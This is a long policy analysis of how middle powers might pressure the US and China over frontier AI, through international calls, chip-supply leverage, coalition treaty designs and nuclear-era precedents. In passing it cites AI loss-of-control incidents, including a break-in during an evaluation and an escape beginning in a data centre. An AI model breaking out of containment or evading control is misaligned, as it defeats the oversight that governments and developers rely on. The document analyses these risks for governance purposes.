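The incidents cited in the Call all concern control, but mandatory testing before deployment would not have prevented the worst of them. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and a model that its developer uses only internally might never undergo that testing. A government worried about such cases would need rules on how companies contain their tests, or a limit that applies before training.

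Shared reporting of incidents fits the evidence better. The Call appeared, signed by Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese, about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. He may have decided to sign before he knew about the breach, but his government had just experienced the delay that shared reporting is meant to shorten.

Critics in civil society thought the Call was too timid. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said the world was losing control of the companies, not the technology. In his view, a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against computer attacks (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He expected prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, to soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

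His remedy is faster than a treaty, but most signatories could not use it. Germany can work through the EU, which can fine companies that want European customers. Kenya and Moldova have much smaller markets, and neither could easily bring an American executive to court. An international institution would be slower but may be more realistic for them.

### Red lines, access and the Paris Call

In September 2025, a year before the Call, the Global Call for AI Red Lines made a stronger request, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow anywhere, and to enforce those prohibitions. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to its press release.

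The 2025 signatories asked for "clear and verifiable red lines", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. The presidents and prime ministers of 2026 asked for testing, reporting and an institution to explore. Unlike the scientists, serving leaders would have to negotiate and carry out whatever they demanded, which probably explains much of the difference.

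The red-lines appeal also names more varied dangers, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, as well as the loss of meaningful human control. The campaign gave examples of red lines but endorsed none in particular. CoinGeek lists several: leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of cyber agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

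All but the cyber example would count as use prohibitions in the scheme of Schwab and colleagues. The cyber-agent rule depends on what a system can do, but it restricts release, not training. A developer could obey every rule on that list and still train a superintelligence, so red lines of this kind would complement a cap but could not replace it, at least for a government that fears the training itself.

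The declaration from India's February 2026 summit in New Delhi concentrated on widening access to AI and spreading its benefits, and it drew no red lines. Only one phrase in the Call addresses that concern: its signatories promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A cap set too low could widen that gap, so a government that cared mostly about access and benefits would want to know the terms of access before it discussed a limit.

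Macron followed with his own initiative on 9 November 2026, a video meeting of about fifty participants that produced the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by describing a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe, useful and "widely available to all", which suggests that France was not seeking a long halt to frontier development.

Six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All but France had already signed the September Call. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Sabah does not list Google, Meta or xAI.

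The signatories agreed to work on a common method for evaluating advanced models, on accountability for everyone in the AI industry, and on sharing information and early warnings. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that the French announcement had no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the announcement "lacks teeth".

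For non-frontier states, the Paris Call has a practical advantage over the September statement because several of the companies whose models worry them have signed it. But because it covers misuse as well as loss of control, it is no clearer about which danger would justify a limit. A superintelligence controlled by one country could pass every evaluation the Call describes.

### Which danger each kind of state stresses

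Official statements vary with a state's position. The table below gives one document for each of ten governments. Where a government signed a joint text, the table shows what that text stresses, which may not cover everything the government fears.

| Government | Position | Statement or rule | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Close US ally | Joint statement with Norway, November 2026 | Security risks, with cybersecurity singled out |
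| Japan | Close US ally | Prime minister's remarks after the Paris meeting | None singled out |
| Australia | Close US ally | Call for Control, September 2026 | Loss of control |
| United Arab Emirates | Host of US data centres | Call for Control, September 2026 | Loss of control |
| India | Large developing state | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical or biological weapons in private hands |
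| South Africa | Large developing state | Call for Control, September 2026 | Loss of control |
| Brazil | Large developing state | Electoral court resolution, 2026 | Synthetic campaign material |
| France | Near the frontier | Macron's speech, September 2026 | Concentration of the best models, then loss of control |
| Norway | Small, rich state | Støre's interview, September 2026 | Companies losing control |
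| Kenya | Lower-income state | Call for Control, September 2026 | Loss of control |

#### Close allies of the United States

America's allies are divided. Germany, Canada and Australia signed the September Call on the first day, and Norway, a NATO member, helped write it. Britain and Japan did not sign that day and were not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, although both countries' leaders took part in Macron's meeting.

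Britain's statements emphasise testing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute, spoke of AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia, and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. British policy at home looks similar. Schwab and colleagues found provisions requiring a public authority to assess AI risks, and a third of these are British. This suggests the government prefers to watch frontier development closely and benefit from it, as one would expect from a country with better access to American models than most.

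Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange between countries on assessing risks, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That position would be hard to reconcile with a cap, which has to be the same everywhere.

An alliance with Washington therefore does not by itself predict a government's position. The earlier argument was that close allies have the weakest reason to want a cap, since they may share in an American victory. The British and Japanese positions fit that argument, but Norway's fits only if its government fears loss of control more than it wants to share in that victory. A missing signature also proves little, because a government can decline to sign over wording or to keep its own initiative separate.

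#### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have a large stake in continued AI growth, including the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. Yet their foreign minister signed the September Call, and most of the sample's domestic prohibitions on loss of control are Emirati.

These positions are compatible. An operator of enormous data centres has a strong interest in keeping AI systems under control, because an escape might begin in its own buildings. It has little interest in a cap that would leave those buildings half empty. Rules about human oversight burden it much less than a cap would, and they may reassure the American companies and officials on whom the project depends. Neighbouring Bahrain went further and also signed the Paris Call.

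#### India, Brazil and South Africa

India endorsed the ministerial statement of the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with the EU and 26 other countries, including the United States. They agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by frontier AI able to help "non-state actors" develop or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This wording is about terrorists and criminals, and it presents governments as the protectors.

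Nine of the twenty countries on the first list of the September Call had also signed at Seoul: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Their focus moved from misuse to loss of control in a little over two years, mainly because of what AI agents did in the summer of 2026. India did not join them in September. Its record fits a state that objects to treaties with two classes of member and has put access first, so its absence does not necessarily mean it is unworried.

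South Africa, by contrast, was absent from the Seoul list but signed in September. Brazil was on neither list, and its binding rules deal with domestic problems. A resolution of its electoral court restricts those who distribute AI-made campaign material, and another resolution regulates the courts' own use of AI. A 2023 bill that would impose duties on AI providers had not passed by July. These three countries are often expected to lead the developing world in AI diplomacy, but nothing in their records suggests a common position on which danger matters most.

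#### France

Among these governments, Macron's has come closest to naming a foreign superintelligence as the danger. In a September speech he said that the best models must not end up with a few people "who would make decisions on behalf of all humanity", or lead to a loss of control. The 24 Chasa article *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reports that he wanted an international organisation partly to prevent such concentration.

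The idea has support across French politics. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing candidate in next year's presidential election, praised Macron's choice. The Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, proposed expert reviews and summits modelled on those for climate change. He also proposed a national agency that would test AI systems before they reach the market, as a medicines agency tests drugs.

However, a government that fears concentration won't necessarily support a cap. A cap at 10²⁴ operations would have stopped Mistral's larger models, and France may expect to reduce concentration by building strong models of its own. Mistral's signature on the Paris Call fits that approach. France would probably find it easier to accept a high cap that restrained only the leaders, because that would reduce both dangers.

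#### Small and poor states

Norway and Finland have more influence over this debate than their size suggests, because they proposed something before larger countries did. They are rich and have capable security services, and they are as exposed to loss of control as any other state without frontier developers. Støre's comparison with arms manufacturers suggests that he is responding to the companies' admissions as much as to any technical finding.

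Kenya signed both the Seoul statement and the September Call, and is drafting an AI bill with mandatory duties for providers. Its programme is ambitious for a country with little power over American developers, and its success depends on others making the same demands. Sierra Leone's leader took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign at first, and Rwanda signed at Seoul. The September Call's request that all regions have access to evaluation and expertise matters most to states like these, which could otherwise judge a frontier model only by what its developer says about it.

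#### The unnamed danger

None of the ten statements mentions the possibility of another government having superintelligence. The reason is unclear. Ministers may think it impossible, or too distant to negotiate about. But a country that relies on American troops or chips also has good reasons not to publicly describe American superiority as a threat. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Loss of control is much easier to raise with American officials present, because ministers can discuss it without accusing anyone of wanting to dominate, and Washington can share the worry.

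## Leverage and designs for a coalition

Neither the September Call nor the Paris Call includes a penalty for refusal. But several governments that might want more than a promise also control supplies that American and Chinese companies need to train larger models. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school in Cambridge, argues that such supplies can give a country leverage far beyond its diplomatic weight. The amount of leverage depends on what the country can withhold, how much withholding it would harm the country itself, and how soon the leading AI countries could find a substitute.

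### Machines, chips, memory and materials

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch government could refuse export licences for new machines or forbid ASML to service installed ones. Stopping service would disrupt chip production sooner than refusing licences, because plants rely on the machines they already have. Dylan writes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that some repairs depend on skills engineers learn only on the job.

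Either threat would be ruinous for ASML. Casteels's *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (2026) reports that Europe supplied less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion. An embargo aimed at American AI companies would also have to cover the plants in Taiwan where TSMC, ASML's largest customer, makes their chips. China aims to make working chips with its own EUV machine by 2028, but Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that most experts consider this unrealistic and think it could take a decade. The United States has a head start because an ASML division in San Diego builds the machines' light source, but it would still need a substitute for the mirrors, which only Germany's Zeiss makes.

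Taiwan could withhold finished chips. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. TSMC's first Arizona plant gives a rough idea of how long replacement might take. The company announced it in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with its own engineers and no obstruction from Taipei. A stoppage would hit American AI companies as soon as their stocks of chips ran out, but it would also put Taiwan at odds with the United States, which it relies on for help against a Chinese invasion.

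China has started making substitutes for chips produced with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can produce small amounts of near-frontier chips without these machines. The chips cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as a fifth of them work.

South Korea's leverage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that the largest of the three producers has about 57 percent of the market and that the concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares) is 4,174. The other two must therefore have 21 or 22 percent each. This means South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make nearly four-fifths of the world's supply, and America's Micron would need to raise its output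 almost fivefold to replace them, which would probably take years. But chips are South Korea's largest export, American troops help defend the country, and both companies run memory plants in China that Beijing could close.

Japan's leverage comes from chipmaking materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Japanese companies among the main makers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, so Japan could hold up a plant by slowing export licences for a few of them. Japan would lose less in sales from this than Taiwan would from a chip embargo, but it may be the easiest threat to get round. When Japan tightened licensing of three such materials for South Korea in 2019, Korean plants kept running, partly on supplies from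 elsewhere, and Japan lifted the measures in 2023.

All four threats would stop new chips from arriving but leave the installed ones running. On the figures given earlier, the United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. In about a hundred days, one percent of them could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. If a fifth of the chips failed every year, about half would still work after three years. If training methods kept improving at their historical rate, each surviving chip would achieve three times as much each year as the year before. A blockade could slow the leaders considerably, but it could not enforce a cap unless they agreed to one.

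### Markets, sites, money and votes

Other holdings are more widespread and mostly easier to replace. The replacement times below are rough judgements.

| Holding | How a threat would work | Cost to the state making it | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets | Exclude or fine AI providers that exceed a limit | Its own firms lose the best models | Depends on demand elsewhere |
| Data-centre sites | Cut off power or refuse permits | Lost investment and a reputation for seizing assets | Months to a few years, if chips and power are available |
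| Capital | Withhold or sell stakes in AI companies | Lost returns | Weeks or months while other investors are keen |
| Votes | Refuse support in the UN and for American initiatives | Little, unless a superpower retaliates | None needed, since both leaders have a Security Council veto |

The EU's market looks like the largest of these sources of leverage, but it may change companies' paperwork more than their models. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a company can train one model for the whole world and write fuller documentation only for Europe. But some researchers point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a signatory would find it expensive to build a laxer version for other markets. A training cap would give the company a harder choice, between keeping its European customers and training its next generation of models.

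Hosting data centres also carries a physical risk. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* reports that the 2026 war between the United States and Iran included the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. A host that threatened to switch off an American data centre could also expect the owner to build its next one elsewhere.

### What the Dutch case shows

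Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about export controls on ASML. Between 2022 and 2024, Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China its immersion machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. Of all the middle powers, the Netherlands should have been best placed to use a monopoly to resist.

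At first the Dutch seemed to get concessions. The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, which American officials described as a "down payment". The two governments reached a deal in January 2023. The Dutch controls followed in June, but Dutch licences then let ASML keep shipping to China for months. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

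The interviews, however, showed that the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance. The Netherlands revoked licences soon after Washington objected to the sales. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to less advanced Dutch machines. It could have gone further from the start under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. One official called it a "pistol on the table". Former officials said they had held back mainly because President Biden valued alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

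The case suggests that American officials would doubt a coalition's threat to cut off America. It is not a full test, because the Dutch were resisting a request to sell less to China and never made such a threat. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it controls something the leader cannot easily replace, if withholding it would hurt the leader more than the middle power, and if the middle power can survive the leader's retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition through ASML, but it fails the other two because ASML relies on American parts and customers.

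American pressure has since grown. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls on China with America's. If they did not, Washington would extend its rules to any machine with even one American component. In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), which relays Reuters and Bloomberg in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the Dutch government would consider EU countermeasures if the bill passed. *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's existing controls as effective. Several European governments are therefore at least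 discussing joint retaliation, although over their freedom to trade with China and not over AI safety.

### Conjecture's agreement

Conjecture's researchers described the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power bets that one superpower will win and then treat it well. They propose that middle powers build joint leverage instead. They want a treaty that can start without either superpower and pressure both to join a verification system like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

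1. Members adopt the verification system themselves and restrict trade with everyone outside it. They control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of non-members' AI services. Conjecture cites the chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation treaties as precedents for such restrictions.
2. The treaty lists red lines for AI research and development, with a penalty attached to each. As an outsider's work becomes more dangerous, the penalties rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
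3. Every member imposes the same penalty at the same time. This tells outsiders in advance what each step will cost, and it spreads any retaliation over the whole coalition.
4. In extreme cases, members treat very dangerous AI development as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to use force in self-defence.
5. The treaty takes effect once its signatories have at least 20 percent of world GDP and at least 20 percent of world population. Until then, governments can show each other that they are willing without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

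Conjecture expects the coalition's growth to reinforce itself, since each new member adds to the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate its rival, which would then have to follow. This last step matters most, and there is little evidence for it. A superpower that joined would also have to stop its own frontier programme, so it would need to value ending the race more than its chance of winning.

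### Who could bring it into force

The 20 percent conditions are easier to meet than they sound, but they strongly favour some combinations. The table shows rounded shares of the world total, based on the IMF's GDP estimates and the UN's population figures for 2025. It gives GDP both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

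| Group | GDP, market rates | GDP, PPP | Population | Meets both conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 18 | 14 | 5 | No |
| India | 4 | 8 | 18 | No |
| EU and India | 22 | 23 | 23 | Yes, on either measure |
| EU and African Union | About 20 | 19 to 20 | 24 | Too close to call |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia | 31 | 24 | 10 | No |
| India and ten other developing economies | 12 | 22 | 35 | Only at PPP |
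| The twenty countries first to sign the September Call | 15 | 12 | 6 | No |

The ten others in the sixth row are Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa, Vietnam and Bangladesh.

The EU and India together pass the threshold at both market rates and purchasing power parity (PPP). At market rates their margin is under two percentage points, and the euro's fall in 2022 would have put them right at the threshold. PPP raises India's share and lowers Europe's, but their total barely changes. The large developing economies pass only at PPP, where their combined share nearly doubles. Market rates are the better guide to sanctions because they reflect what a country can buy and sell abroad, while PPP is the better guide to how many people's livelihoods a coalition represents.

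The population condition is harder to meet. India has about 18 percent of the world's people. A coalition without India, China or the United States would need countries with a third of the people in the rest of the world. A treaty on these terms therefore needs either India or a very large number of smaller countries, and India has long resisted such bargains. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed out of the September Call.

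The conditions for entry into force also do not measure control over chips. The EU and India would bring ASML and Zeiss into the coalition, but Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory-chip makers and Japan's materials suppliers would remain outside. If economies are measured at purchasing power parity, the eleven developing economies could bring the treaty into force with almost no chip-making leverage. Taiwan would be especially hard to add, because most countries do not recognise it as a state and Beijing opposes its membership of international bodies. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which might serve as a model. A better test would also require the coalition to control some essential step in making AI chips.

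### Pressure and defection

The United States could approach the coalition's members separately, offering one an exemption and threatening another with tariffs or the loss of military support. Casteels notes that Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time, and that EU law leaves export control to national governments. The Netherlands could therefore be left to face US pressure over ASML on its own, even if the EU had signed the treaty. China could likewise pressure individual countries that depend on its market.

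Conjecture proposes that members share the losses from retaliation and penalise those who leave. Sharing works fairly well for financial losses, since other members can compensate an exporter for lost sales, but badly for security. No fund could replace American troops in South Korea, and a coalition without a strong army cannot offer Taiwan much protection. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage defection, but they would also discourage governments from joining.

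Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", with large rewards for any member that defects. Using this report's payoffs, consider a state with a winner's advantage *W* of 0.2, a catastrophe cost *C* of 2 and a cap worth 0.5 to it. It expects 0.38 from a race, so it would gain 0.12 from a cap. If its departure cut the coalition's chance of success by 20 percentage points, leaving would lower its expected payoff by 0.024, and a modest favour from Washington would be enough to win it over. For a state that fears total subordination (*W* = 1), the same departure would lower the expected payoff by 0.16, nearly seven times as much. A small member whose departure hardly affects the outcome loses almost nothing by leaving, whatever its *W*, so it has a strong incentive to leave the burden to others.

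This is why supporters of the plan stress conviction. A government that joined for commercial reasons could be won over with better commercial terms. It would be much harder to win over a government whose leaders believed that even a safe superintelligence would end their country's independence. However, none of the official statements discussed earlier expresses that belief.

### The claim to self-defence

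Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test requires a need so immediate that it leaves no choice of means. A company training a model over several months would hardly meet that test. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Coalition members cannot change these rules by agreement among themselves, because a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it.

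The argument for stretching the rule is that a superintelligence might make defence impossible before any armed attack, in which case a state that waited for one would act too late. This is a serious argument, but any state could use it against any technology it feared, and a superpower could use it against a middle power's laboratories.

Whatever its legality, striking a superpower would be extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see covert sabotage as the milder option but worry that AI-driven surveillance may make it infeasible. A state determined to stop a rival might then consider firing missiles at a data centre, which would risk nuclear escalation. The two authors still think deterrence deserves study, because it could freeze AI progress at the level it had reached when the threat took effect. But most middle powers couldn't make this threat credibly. Few could reach an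 American or Chinese data centre, and only France, Britain and India among them have nuclear weapons to deter retaliation.

Scher and colleagues also allow military action as a last resort. But the United States and China would be among the enforcers of their treaty, so the likely target would be a much weaker hold-out. Conjecture's clause would instead make the coalition threaten the strongest states in the world.

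### How long the option lasts

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty with Scher, judges six of them difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse, including further improvements in training methods and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

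The main reason to hurry is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run, and the files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. If a developer built a model that could automate AI research, nobody could later prove that every copy had been deleted. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller clusters for forbidden uses. Barnett also cites estimates that training methods improve by as much as sixtyfold a year, far above the threefold rate assumed earlier. At that pace, a strict cap without limits on research would become useless within a year or two.

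Barnett sees no clear "point of no return" that governments could wait for, so he recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. He would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offer them remote access instead, because a few large data centres are easier to watch. This is awkward for middle powers, because governments that want computing capacity on their own soil, as Finland's foreign minister does, would be asked to give up some of it to preserve the option of a cap.

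Barnett also wants chip-making to stay concentrated in a few places, but the coalition's threats could undermine this. Every credible threat to withhold machines or memory, even one never carried out, gives Washington and Beijing a reason to build their own supply. If they succeed, the middle powers lose their leverage and inspectors lose the narrow supply chain that makes new chips easy to count, which could leave the world harder to govern.

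Conjecture thinks that diplomacy and trade pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is only a few years away, it may accept very large losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation might not stop it. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, similarly argues that some powerful actors will be so drawn to winning that nobody can deter them, and that states have to make building superintelligence impossible. It models the coalition on wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. In most of its examples, though, the strongest states felt threatened themselves.

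### A cap without every country

A common objection to any cap is that development would move to countries that had not signed. MIRI replies that not every country has to join as long as the coalition controls chips. Most hold-outs could not make AI chips, the coalition would refuse to sell them any, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. To attract hold-outs, they would offer access to supervised computing for safe uses, and rich members would help poor ones with the costs.

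States that stayed out would face severe penalties. Members could refuse to import a hold-out's AI services, deny it materials, and escalate through sanctions and cyber operations to seizing or disabling its hardware if it moved towards superintelligence. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters. A state without frontier AI could therefore help impose a cap, but it could also have one imposed on it.

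MIRI's argument is fairly convincing for the coalition it describes, which includes the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. MIRI considers it vital that the countries with very large stocks of chips join. Conjecture's coalition begins without the two countries that hold about 82 percent of the world's AI compute. If it included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, it could control much of the flow of new chips but almost none of the existing stock. The chip argument therefore shows how a middle-power coalition could keep other countries from starting to race, but not how it could make the leaders stop.

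### Trading leverage for access

Forethought proposes that middle powers use the same chips and machines as leverage to get access to frontier AI, out of concern that allies could end up as "supplicants". Middle powers would build secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed use of their models. Capacity abroad would also give the companies more bargaining power with their own government. Once the companies go public, middle powers could buy large stakes on condition of continued access. They could also support American foreign policy, and build up the factories, robots and energy supplies that any owner of advanced AI would need.

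Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) describe South Korea as already using its alignment with the United States to build industrial and geopolitical leverage. They consider it an open question whether Seoul can keep that balance.

Forethought accepts that friendship alone may not secure access to American models, so its plan also needs a threat. It says middle powers should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington withholds its best models and Beijing offers its own. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. The threat would also be hard to carry out. American export rules already apply to the Dutch chip-making machines, which use light sources from California. By selling its best chips to China, Taiwan would be arming the state most likely to invade it.

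Its boldest proposal is a "kill switch", under which the United States would let its allies destroy American data centres if it broke its promise of access. This would give allies leverage even after superintelligence existed, when Washington might no longer need Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips. But a coalition strong enough to win this concession could probably also win inspections and a cap, and Washington would have similar reasons to refuse all three.

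The record on access to AI chips and models is mixed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the sudden American restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China in 2025, which Washington later reversed, and the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's models. Both cases suggest that supply depends more on current politics than on promises. An exchange renewed every year, such as chips for one year's access to models, would be more reliable than a single bargain about the distant future. It would last as long as the leaders needed the chips.

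The bargain also works against a cap. Data centres for American companies add capacity at the frontier, investment speeds up training, and equipment sold to China would strengthen America's main rival. Forethought would still ask for a pause if the United States were heading for total dominance, but by then a government that had tied its industry to frontier AI would have a lot to lose from a pause.

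### Governing deployment instead

Leicht's essay addresses AI safety advocates who lobby middle-power governments. He thinks that trying to steer American AI development from abroad wastes scarce influence. His earlier work argued that middle powers must choose a patron or make themselves indispensable.

The first is that it doesn't work. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and a company that finds a rule too burdensome can enlist the US government against it. He thinks market rules shape foreign products best when officials write them quietly, before politicians notice. AI is now too prominent for that, and no American government will let other countries dictate its policy. He also thinks the UN is powerless when a major power opposes it.

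The second is that trying does harm. Americans come to associate AI safety with foreign control, which weakens its supporters in Washington. At home, governments distrust advisers who ask them to use national leverage for a global cause. Leicht praises Conjecture's paper for honestly describing what it would take to change frontier development, but treats that description as a reason to give up.

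Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI that others build. He argues that they should invest in defences against misuse, because their citizens will be attractive targets for criminals and their governments have paid less attention to the danger. European rearmament provides money and a political reason to do this. Middle powers should also protect their economies, because a government cannot easily tax or redistribute the profits of a foreign AI company. *Import Imperatives* adds that they should plan how they import AI and use what leverage they have to negotiate better terms, a position close to Forethought's on bargaining.

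Leicht's case is strong on Washington's current politics but weaker if conditions change, as he concedes. He says that countries with large positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" that would be economically suicidal to use, but that a few bad years might drive them to use it anyway. The summer of 2026 may have brought those years closer. His programme would help with criminal attacks and lost jobs, but better firewalls in Europe would not stop an American developer from losing control of a superintelligence or using one to dominate Europe.

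### The assumptions that decide

The choice between these strategies depends mostly on how bad a loss of control would be. A promise of access can make a safe American victory better for an ally, but it does not reduce the 15 percent risk that the winner loses control. Suppose a state faces a winner's advantage of 0.6, which a deal would cut to 0.3 if Washington kept its word. The deal is worth 0.255 to the state if it is sure Washington will do so, and about 0.13 if it sees only a 50 percent chance of that. Suppose also that joining a coalition means losing 0.1 through retaliation and reduced trade, and that success brings a cap worth 0.5. With a catastrophe cost *C* of 2, the coalition beats the deal only if its chance of success is above roughly 50 percent. With *C* at 10, a chance of 14 percent is enough, because the harm a cap could prevent grows while the value of the deal stays the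 same.

Leicht would answer that 14 percent is far too optimistic. If the chance is 1 or 2 percent, the coalition loses even at *C* = 10, and the sensible course is to bargain and strengthen defences. Someone who puts extinction at *C* = 100 would accept that chance. Supporters and critics of the coalition thus disagree about both the chance and *C*, and evidence about Washington's reactions could settle only the first. Most of this dispute doesn't affect work on defence, which a state can do alone and benefit from whatever others decide. A government can combine it with either of the other strategies, although Leicht worries that advocates who push for a global cap will lose the credibility to help with defence.

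The second decisive assumption is how many more chips superintelligence would need. If the installed stock is nearly enough, a coalition's embargo would come too late, and so would Forethought's threat to withhold chips. If the leaders need several more generations of hardware, ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could delay them for years, which would help a state seeking either a cap or a better bargain. That leverage would last until the leaders built their own supply, which may take a decade for EUV machines and much less for some chemicals.

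States with this leverage cannot use it both to secure model access and to press for a cap. A Dutch government that had pledged its machines to the United States in exchange for model access could not credibly threaten to withhold them to win a cap, and one that joined Conjecture's coalition would immediately put its access at risk. India is less constrained because it has little to withhold from chip makers, but its 18 percent of the world's population could determine whether a coalition treaty takes effect, so it could seek concessions from both sides.

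## Pressing Washington and Beijing: precedents and the response in 2026

No middle power has yet carried out any of these threats. But states without nuclear weapons have spent more than sixty years trying to restrain the nuclear powers, mostly by argument. Three of their campaigns had very different results, largely because of what the nuclear powers already wanted in each case.

### Ireland's resolutions, 1958 to 1961

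In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to set up a committee on the danger of more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. He did not ask anyone to disarm. A key paragraph of his draft won 37 votes with none against, but 44 delegations, including the United States, abstained, and he withdrew the draft.

Aiken returned each year with different wording. In 1959 the Assembly suggested an agreement under which nuclear powers would not hand control of their weapons to other states, and other states would not make any. The Soviet bloc abstained because the wording would let Washington keep weapons in allied countries under American control. The 1960 text asked for a voluntary halt until there was a treaty. Moscow voted in favour and Washington abstained, objecting to an open-ended promise that nobody could check. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously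 adopted Ireland's Resolution 1665. It asked the nuclear states not to "relinquish control" of their weapons, so American bombs in West Germany could stay there under American guard.

Both superpowers already wanted most of this. American law restricted the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries, and Moscow was determined to keep them away from West Germany. The resolution required neither of them to give up a warhead. Even so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until July 1968, nearly ten years after Aiken's first draft, partly because Washington spent years on a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews. Ireland contributed a formula that both sides could accept.

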